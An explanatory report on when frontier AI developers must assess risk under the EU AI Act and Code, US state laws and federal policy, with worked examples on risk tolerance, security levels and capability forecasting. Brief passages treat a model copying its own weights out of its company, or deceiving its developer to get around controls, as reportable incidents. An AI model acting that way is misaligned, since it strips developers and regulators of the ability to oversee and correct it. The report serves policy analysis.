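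A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework. The framework divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier and decide who is responsible for managing the risks. Much of this is the planning step of ordinary risk management.

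The signatory must then run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in the framework. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the tools available to the model, or the computing power the model uses when answering. For example, a signatory might test after every doubling of training compute, and again before giving the model to all its staff. If the results are worrying, it should investigate further or carry out a full assessment.

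The Code requires these evaluations throughout the "entire model lifecycle". Under the Commission's guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, so it excludes earlier planning and small experiments.

In a full assessment, the signatory takes each systemic risk through the usual steps from identification to treatment, and repeats them until every risk is acceptable. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory must include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards may fail. At a minimum, the signatory must complete this process before placing the model on the market. It may reuse earlier results that still apply.

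Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. On paper, this applies well before release, so a developer whose half-trained model already exceeded its risk limits would have to reduce the risks before continuing. But the Code guarantees a full assessment only before release, so a decision made during training may be based only on the lighter tests.

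By the time of release, the signatory must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the signatory sends an interim version that justifies the decision to proceed. The public might therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released.

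After release, the signatory monitors the model and updates the report when something undermines the report's reasoning. If the signatory plans a change to the model that would undermine that reasoning, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed model. The signatory generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply both before and after a model's release. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A model copying its own weights out of the company counts as a cybersecurity breach.

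The precautionary principle appears in one of the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how people interpret the commitments. Signatories recognise that the principle matters most where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. They should therefore project current trends in adoption and research forward when they identify risks. This is a mild form of precaution, because the recital calls for forecasting but not for stopping when developers are unsure.

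### The Code's two deadlines

A signatory must finish and approve its framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission or two weeks before it places the model on the market, whichever comes first.

Take a developer that notifies on 1 March and plans to release the model on 20 March. Four weeks after notification is 29 March, which is after the release. Two weeks before release is 6 March, so the developer has to meet that date. The four-week rule takes over when more than six weeks separate notification from release:

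| Notification | Release | Four-week rule | Two-week rule | Framework due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 20 March | 29 March | 6 March | 6 March |
| 1 March | 12 April | 29 March | 29 March | 29 March |
| 1 March | 1 June | 29 March | 18 May | 29 March |

The AI Office must then receive an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval.

If a developer notifies the Commission only 19 days before releasing a model, the notification was probably late. Developers normally know their compute budget before pretraining starts, and pretraining alone usually takes longer than 19 days. One innocent explanation is that the developer added more reinforcement learning than it had planned, which pushed total training compute over 10²⁵ FLOP.

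In the earlier example, the developer notifies on 19 January, before a training run that begins in February. Its framework is then due by 16 February, perhaps six months before anyone outside the company uses the model. The Code can therefore require a developer to write down its risk tolerance around the start of training, but only because the Act makes the developer notify early. A developer that has signed the Code for a previous model should already have a framework to update.

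### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of the California law's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

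Both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, and include the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. If the company and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

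A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the Californian framework must cover, including security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It does not have to assess a model before training it. It is also somewhat unclear when the framework begins to apply to a particular model. Read literally, New York's definition covers only models whose training has already used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it may not cover a half-trained model even though the law already covers its developer.

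The laws do require a company to follow its own framework. If the company writes that it will test for hacking skills every month during training, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to do so and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that starts risk management early can therefore make this a legal duty by writing it into its framework. The penalties also give companies a reason to leave such promises out.

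The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model, with no waiting period required between the two. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, except to outside evaluators for testing.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few duties in force anywhere that apply to models the developer may never release.

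Only New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles the registration rule for pathogens but requires much less. The developer gives its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and nobody inspects its security. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. The state at least learns whom to contact, and the office in charge may add reporting requirements by regulation.

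Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. New York defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face caused no such harm, so a similar incident would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU Code, which requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, fits such an incident better.

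Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

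How much early work companies do under these laws will depend partly on officials' decisions. Singer and colleagues list decisions California still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. A framework with only general statements about testing before release would give the state little basis for checking whether the company had begun in time.

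### Federal policy in the United States

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary federal process for vetting the most advanced models for national security risks, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the process covers. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that developers can ask about a model while it is still under development, so contact with the government can begin before training ends.

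Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. News reports described this as a month before public release, but Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places it before release to "trusted partners", who may receive the model earlier than the public. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Outsiders cannot check the rest of the scheme's timetable because the government has kept the details secret. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would begin to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to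 release information about it.

The government also has binding powers outside the scheme. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). A developer can decline the vetting but may still have to withdraw a model afterwards.

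Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and would forbid them to deploy a model that did not comply. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals that would all let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could extend oversight to the training stage. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

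### Gaps before release

Kwon and Casper examined the EU Act and Code, the laws in California and New York, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as they stood in January 2026. In their view, the assumption that risk begins when a model enters the market leaves three gaps in how these rules treat models that a company uses only internally.

The California and New York laws cover "extensive" internal use but do not define the term, so it is unclear whether a hundred engineers using a model for a week would count. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a developer to cooperate with evaluators whether or not it deploys the model, but the bill's ban would apply only once the model leaves the developer's custody.

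The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank's own model for deciding on loans would probably qualify, but a model that only helps researchers design its successor might not. Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most models in serious internal use, because a company normally builds them into a larger system first, and one of the Act's recitals treats putting such a system into service as placing the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

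Another gap arises because developers assess a model at fixed times, but the model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January and then changes every day in February through fine-tuning, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The American state laws rely on summaries every three months, plus any triggers in the company's own framework. The EU Code's requirements depend on changes in capability, which suits the problem better, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

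Authorities still lack information about models kept inside a company. Users' complaints and researchers' tests provide information about released models that developers do not control, but almost none of this exists for internal models. An authority may have the power to demand documents about such a model but not know that it exists. The states receive summaries without the underlying data. In the EU, developers must submit the detailed report only when a model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly see the general framework and reports of serious incidents.

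Independent audits in Illinois may narrow this last gap from 2028, since auditors can examine records that the state never receives. The audits will do less to fix problems with the law's scope, because compliance auditors must use the law's definitions.

Kwon and Casper also describe possible remedies without endorsing any of them. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This trigger would follow the risk closely, but an authority would depend on the company to report it. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model internally would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

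### Why lawmakers chose release

Duties tied to release are easier to enforce because outsiders can see when a release happens and a company can't easily dispute the date. An authority can therefore enforce them without keeping inspectors in the building. The move from trying a model to depending on it may have no clear date, even to people inside the company.

Starting later also protects research. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, and it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, some of which are about safety. For example, O'Brien and colleagues had to train several models to find out whether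 filtering worked. Having to assess each one fully beforehand would have made the study slower and more expensive without making anyone noticeably safer. Companies also have a fair interest in keeping unreleased methods secret from competitors.

These arguments justify leaving small experiments alone, but they are much weaker for the few companies that train models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Their training runs take months of planning and produce contracts and electricity bills, so an authority could verify the training as well as the release. The EU's notification rule already uses planned compute. Compute is a crude measure of danger, so it is a poor basis for banning a model but a reasonable one for asking its developer to send a notice, protect the weights and write down a risk tolerance. Some proposals would also have an outside body review the plan before training starts.

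Internal use is the hardest stage to cover because it is less visible than release and more dangerous than a small experiment. The summaries in California and New York are a modest start. The incidents of 2026 happened before or away from release, so it would make sense for lawmakers to define "extensive" use next, even if the first definition is a rough one based on the number of staff or the systems the model can reach.

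### The instruments compared

The table shows what each instrument specifically asks for at each stage, as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Planning | Training | Internal use | Release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Map risks and decide whether to proceed | Measure and manage risks | Measure and manage risks | Decide whether to deploy | Monitor |
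| ISO/IEC 23894 | No, guidance only | Begin risk management | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but auditors can certify it | Assess at intervals the company sets | Same, and for significant changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Seoul commitments | No | Assess "as appropriate" | Assess "as appropriate" | Nothing specific | Assess before deployment | Assess across the lifecycle |
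| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Reduce risks through design | Test as appropriate | Test before putting into service | Test before sale | Monitor and update |
| EU AI Act, models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Notify within two weeks of knowing the threshold will be crossed | Notify within two weeks of crossing it, if not done before | Some uses count as placing on the market | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents |
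| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with the Act | Framework within four weeks of notification | Lighter evaluations at trigger points | Lighter evaluations at trigger points | Framework two weeks before; full assessment and report | Monitor, update and report incidents |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Nothing specific | Follow the published framework | Send summaries, normally every three months | Publish a transparency report | Review the framework yearly; report incidents |
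| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement | Follow the published framework | Send summaries, normally every three months | Publish a transparency report | Review the framework yearly; report incidents |
| US voluntary framework | No, and its text is secret | Nothing known | Ask whether the model is covered | Nothing known | Give access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Nothing known |

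## Work that can be done before training starts

A developer can do most of its risk management before training starts, whether or not a law requires it. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, argue for doing so because some safeguards take a long time to build. They also argue that a team working well ahead of release feels less commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet a deadline.

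The latest date a developer can start work on a safeguard depends on how long the work takes and when the safeguard will be needed. If securing a model's weights takes a year, and the developer expects the model to be worth stealing three months into training, the work has to start nine months before training begins.

Commercial pressure is harder to plan around. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Uber, whose engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car in 2018 because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' cars. The car killed a pedestrian. If an AI company sets a safety limit early, managers can still weaken it as release approaches, but they have to overturn a written decision to do so.

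### The procedure in order

The developer starts by listing risks already described elsewhere, for example in the AI Risk Repository, a public database. Campos and colleagues would let the developer leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require it to record why.

Next, the developer models how each risk could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. In an AI scenario, criminals might steal a model's weights, use the model to find a flaw in a company's software, break in and demand a ransom. Each step should be specific enough for someone to estimate its probability. Nobody can model every scenario, so the developer concentrates on the most severe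 and probable ones.

The developer then sets its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability of a certain amount of damage per year. Campos and colleagues think a regulator should set it, as in aviation, but in early 2025 they knew of no AI developer that had stated its tolerance this way, and no regulator had set one for developers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide. They describe a British nuclear rule under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

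Engineers can't measure the chance of a disaster directly, so the developer translates its risk tolerance into key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). A KRI threshold is usually a test score that indicates the model is dangerous enough to need a particular safeguard. Some KRIs track events outside the lab, such as how often criminals use language models.

Each KRI threshold comes with a KCI threshold, the minimum the safeguard must achieve. A containment threshold might set how hard the weights must be to steal, and a deployment threshold might limit how many conversations a month get round the model's restrictions. Very capable models will also need what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes, which give positive evidence that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so. No such process gave strong guarantees for language models in early 2025, so Campos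 and colleagues ask developers for a credible plan to create one.

Finally, the developer forecasts which KRI thresholds the new model will cross and starts building the matching safeguards. If a safeguard is not ready when the model crosses its threshold, development has to stop until it is. The developer records each risk, its indicators and the person responsible for it in a risk register.

### How two of the numbers settle the third

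Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

The security levels come from the research institute RAND and run from 1 to 5. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own employees from stealing the weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no AI company had reached level 3. Keeping out a state's hackers takes level 4 or 5.

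The example comes without a calculation, but a simplified one with invented figures shows how it could work. Suppose the damage can happen only if criminals steal the weights. The yearly risk is then:

chance of theft × chance that the thieves cause $500 million in damage

Better security lowers the chance of theft, and a more capable model raises the chance of damage afterwards.

| Cybench score | Chance of damage if stolen | Risk at level 2 (20% chance of theft) | Risk at level 3 (8%) | Risk at level 4 (2%) |
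|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 10% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

With a tolerance of 1% and a model that scores 60%, the developer needs level 3, because level 2 leaves a risk of 2%. If it cannot get beyond level 3, it can build the model that scores 60% within its tolerance, but not the one that scores 80%. Building the stronger model would mean accepting a risk of 2% a year, regardless of the tolerance it has published.

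Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer controls its risk mainly by limiting what its models can do. A developer that never sets a risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily find out what that level is.

The 1% tolerance covers all routes to the same damage combined. At level 3, the model that scores 60% uses 0.8 percentage points of it. That leaves 0.2 points for every other route, including customers who trick the model into helping with an attack. Securing the weights doesn't stop those customers, so the developer also needs a deployment KCI.

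Real models soon passed the score in the example. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), its report on the model's abilities and risks, gives a score of 82% on most of the Cybench exercises, compared with 60% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 scored 93%, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to show differences between them. Because a KRI can stop working within a year, a developer should prepare harder tests before training.

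Anthropic's safety policy at the time had no threshold for hacking skill. The policy covered catastrophes that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths in a single incident, and the company was unsure whether a cyberattack could cause that much harm. It still tested for hacking skill and added safeguards. A company with a risk tolerance based on $500 million in damage would have found it much harder to justify having no threshold.

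### Where the numbers would come from

A real version of the table would need evidence linking test scores to crime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried to get this from cybersecurity experts in a two-hour workshop. The experts considered a gang that tricks a large company's staff with targeted emails, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. They made estimates only for the malware step, at which the gang would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

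The researchers showed the experts five Cybench exercises, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if its AI model could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that had mastered Cybench. The experts disagreed widely. Only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread a question.

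Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to model nine complete kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year as:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 50 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage when they succeed, the expected damage is $10 million. If AI doubles both the number of gangs and their success rate, it rises to $40 million. (These figures are invented.)

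For one kind of ransomware attack, nine experts each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware attack, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human and model estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

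Much of the data is missing, so better experts would not fix all of this. Criminals do not publish their failed attacks, and companies often keep quiet about successful ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree.

These models also estimate average damage, which is not enough to check a limit like the one in the fictional example. An average of $5 million a year could mean $5 million every year, or a 1% chance each year of $500 million and no damage otherwise. A developer would also have to estimate how much the damage varies.

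If the 0.8% in the table could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk might be anywhere from 0.08% to 8%, and the developer could not tell whether the risk was within its tolerance. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, but relying mainly on the thresholds, because a developer can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than its risk. They also warn that a company whose plans depend on a low risk estimate has an incentive to produce one.

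### Forecasting which thresholds a model will cross

Scaling laws are good at predicting a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. But a KRI is usually a score on a task, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can have quite different scores.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, task scores followed no predictable curve. Some rose and fell as models grew, some showed no trend and others jumped suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reported that as few as 39% of the tasks scaled reliably. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by researchers at Apple, found that scores on several popular benchmarks rose predictably with the training budget.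 Both results can be right because some tasks are more predictable than others, so a developer has to check whether each dangerous skill scales predictably before trusting a forecast of it.

Forecasting is hardest when small models score close to zero, because there is then no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by giving the small models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, much as they do when models grow, so the researchers could fit a single curve to both effects. Leaving out some details about its upper and lower limits, the curve is:

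score = σ(aC + bH + c)

C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate a, b and c from small models given hints, then set H to zero and C to its value for the planned model.

Suppose H is the share of the solution shown to the model, a is 1 and b is 5. Showing the model 20% of the solution then helps as much as using ten times the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and shown 60% of each solution would score the same as one trained with 10²³ FLOP and shown none.

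Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the school mathematics score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. For this forecast, the small models received hints from a second model that could see the solutions and influenced each word they chose. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several families of models and three tests.

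This is encouraging for anyone trying to forecast a skill that small models lack. But the researchers have tested the method only on mathematics and exam questions with known answers, not yet on long tasks such as breaking into a network.

Forecasts for frontier models have other limits. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ordinary forecasts were useful only if they drew on models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. To forecast a 10²⁶ FLOP model, a developer would first need one of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Most methods also require a family of similar models in several sizes, which a developer may not have for a new design. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute.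 An early forecast can thus be wrong because the developer later improves its reinforcement learning.

Forecasts can improve once early results are available. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict later scores from earlier ones and from detailed loss figures. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary curve. Developers should therefore repeat their forecasts during training.

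One published forecast of hacking skill can now be checked. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended the trend in users' ratings of new models and converted the ratings into test scores. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 55% on Cybench with simple tools, or 66% with the best tools and prompts. Opus 4.5 had already scored 82% in November 2025. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, their higher forecast was 87%, and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, according to the software company Vellum.

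When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on older models, its typical error was about 10 points, compared with 8 to 20 for the five alternatives. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for newer models that use more computing power while answering.

If a developer with a Cybench threshold of 60% had trusted the 55% forecast, it would have put off its security work, and its safeguards would have been late. With a 10-point margin for error, it would have started as soon as the forecast reached 50%. A wider margin means paying for some safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, so the widest margins should be kept for the safeguards that take longest to put in place and for the worst harms.

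### What has to wait for the model

Campos and colleagues leave two main tasks for the period between the start of training and release. One is measuring the KRIs, and the other is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. In practice, testing safeguards against misuse also has to wait, because a developer can design a safeguard in advance but cannot be sure it works until people have attacked it on the new model.

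| Task | Before training | Once there is a model to test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | List known risks and model how they cause harm | Let testers search for unexpected ones |
| Setting limits | Choose the tolerance, KRI thresholds and KCI thresholds | Revise them if testers find a new danger |
| Measuring abilities | Write the tests and forecast the scores | Run the tests |
| Protecting the weights | Build the security and have outsiders audit it | Keep checking that it works |
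| Preventing misuse | Build filters and try them on an earlier model | Attack them on the new model |
| Training data | Choose and filter the data | Train again if the data were wrong |

Testers need to search freely because early risk models can be wrong about how harm happens. Campos and colleagues point out that a model could help with a biological weapon even if it didn't learn the relevant biology in training, because users can supply that biology in a long document. A developer who assumes the knowledge must come from training would miss this risk.

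Some evidence supports the objection that all of this is paperwork about a system that does not exist yet. One forecast of hacking skill was 16 points too low, and estimates of the same risk differed tenfold. Such figures are too unreliable for a developer to use them to declare an untrained model safe.

But much of the early work doesn't depend on knowing the model's exact abilities. A risk model like the one in the table covers any score, so the developer can look up the right row after testing and use the same table for its next model. Strong security will be useful for any model worth stealing.

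An early assessment can be judged by which decisions it could change, such as which skills the training will reward. In July 2026 SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive hacking tasks. Opus 5 was nearly as good as the company's most capable system, Mythos 5, at finding flaws in software, but much worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap this decision caused. But a developer has to make such a decision before that training begins, and an early assessment can inform it.

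### Sharing plans with governments

So far, only the developer needs to see any of this work. The mildest way to involve outsiders is to tell them what is coming. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose before a large run:

- when training will start and end, and how much compute it will use;
- what the training data contain, for example whether they include biological sequences;
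- what the company expects the model to be able to do, and whether it will approach any risk threshold;
- where the computers are and how the company protects them;
- who will test the model and how many weeks they will have.

This would help outside testers have staff ready, and government security agencies could help protect the training run from spies. After release, anyone could compare what the company did with what it had promised.

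Officials could also check the answers against each other. Suppose a company says it will train for 60 days on 50,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That comes to:

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

If the company has declared only 10²⁵ FLOP, officials should ask what the chips will be doing for the other 90% of the time.

Belfield considers three objections. One is the burden, which should be small because a company planning such a run already has this information. That is true of dates and compute, but a company may never have forecast its model's abilities. The duty would burden such a company more, and would also reveal that it had skipped the forecast.

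Another objection is that the disclosures could help attackers. Belfield suggests telling the public only whether security is good enough and giving the details to the government. Data can be stolen from governments too, so officials should collect only the details they will use. The last objection is that the disclosures could reveal trade secrets, since a rival that learns a company's training dates can guess when that company will release a model. Belfield would weigh each item's commercial sensitivity against its value to the public, and have companies share the most sensitive items only with the government.

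### Requiring approval for large training runs

In the 2024 paper, Belfield describes how a requirement to give notice of training runs could develop into a requirement to get approval for them. Companies would first have to notify the government of large runs, as the EU now requires above a compute threshold. As models became more dangerous, companies would have to submit a risk assessment before training, perhaps as a safety case, and independent experts would comment on it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips.

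An authority that can refuse a training run can prevent a dangerous model from existing, which no later check can do. Nobody can then steal the model or misuse it inside the company.

Belfield expects the cost to be low, because only a few companies can afford such runs and each carries out one or two a year. Companies may need approval more often than that. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, although a new release doesn't always require a new pretraining run. Delay could also be expensive. If a company's computers cost $5 million a day (an invented figure) and stand idle during a 60-day review, the review costs $300 million. The review costs far less if the company applies while it is still running small experiments.

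The proposal also assumes that progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case for the proposal would be much weaker if better algorithms let companies build equally capable models with less compute, or if companies could spread training across many small sites. A regulator watching only the largest runs would then miss dangerous ones.

A more basic difficulty is that the regulator would have to judge a forecast. It might approve a run because the company expects a Cybench score of 55%, and the model might then score 82%. If the regulator allowed for errors of that size, it would refuse many harmless runs. Until forecasts of dangerous skills improve, it would make more sense to base approval on things an inspector can check, such as whether the company has reached security level 3.

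### Banning some kinds of system

CFG wants governments to rule out some systems before anyone builds them, and points to proposals to restrict AI agents that plan over long periods. It also wants countries to cooperate on AI development, so that companies feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. A ban could be worthwhile if a system might do irreversible harm during training and no known safeguard would contain it. Companies would also know which projects to avoid before they spent any money on them.

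The objections are strongest when the ban covers an ability, such as long-term planning. Planning is useful for running a laboratory or a building project as well as for causing harm, and a general-purpose model may become good at it without its developer trying to teach it. The developer might discover only after training that it had broken the law. If only one country banned such systems, it would lose their benefits, while companies elsewhere could go on building them.

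Lawmakers could enforce a ban on particular data or training methods more easily than a ban on a whole kind of system, because a company chooses its data and methods and an inspector can check the records. For example, a law might forbid training a model on certain details about dangerous viruses outside approved laboratories. It would not stop a model from acquiring the same ability in some other way, and it would hinder some vaccine researchers. If the law proved mistaken, lawmakers could still repeal it more easily than the broader ban.

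## Assessing risk while a model is being trained and tested

Once training starts, a developer can check its forecasts against the unfinished model. A thorough assessment takes weeks, so the developer has to decide in advance when to do one. It also needs to notice and respond to problems between assessments. OpenAI changed how it does this in 2026, after models it was testing harmed another company.

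### What sets off an assessment

Developers schedule assessments by training compute, elapsed time or stage of development, and the EU Code allows all three. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Such policies commonly call for tests during training and before and after deployment.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework used compute to decide when to test a model. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, summarises the rule as testing for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubles. Effective compute includes improvements in algorithms, so making training twice as efficient counts the same as using twice as much computation. At each check, OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous skills, then test it with and without safeguards. Without the fine-tuning, a half-trained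 model might look harmless only because it had not yet learned to follow instructions.

Compute is easy to count, but a model's abilities can change with little extra compute. Reinforcement learning that adds 10% to the compute already used would not trigger a check under a rule that requires one at each doubling, yet it may teach the model to use a web browser and work on its own for hours. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* acknowledged in 2025 that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company therefore built automated tests that could keep up with these improvements, alongside slower investigations by experts.

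A developer can test a model at set stages, such as before reinforcement learning begins and again before giving it tools, to catch changes that come with a particular stage. Checks at regular intervals catch gradual improvements that don't belong to any one stage. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for a check after every fourfold increase in effective compute and another every three months.

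### Four checks or two

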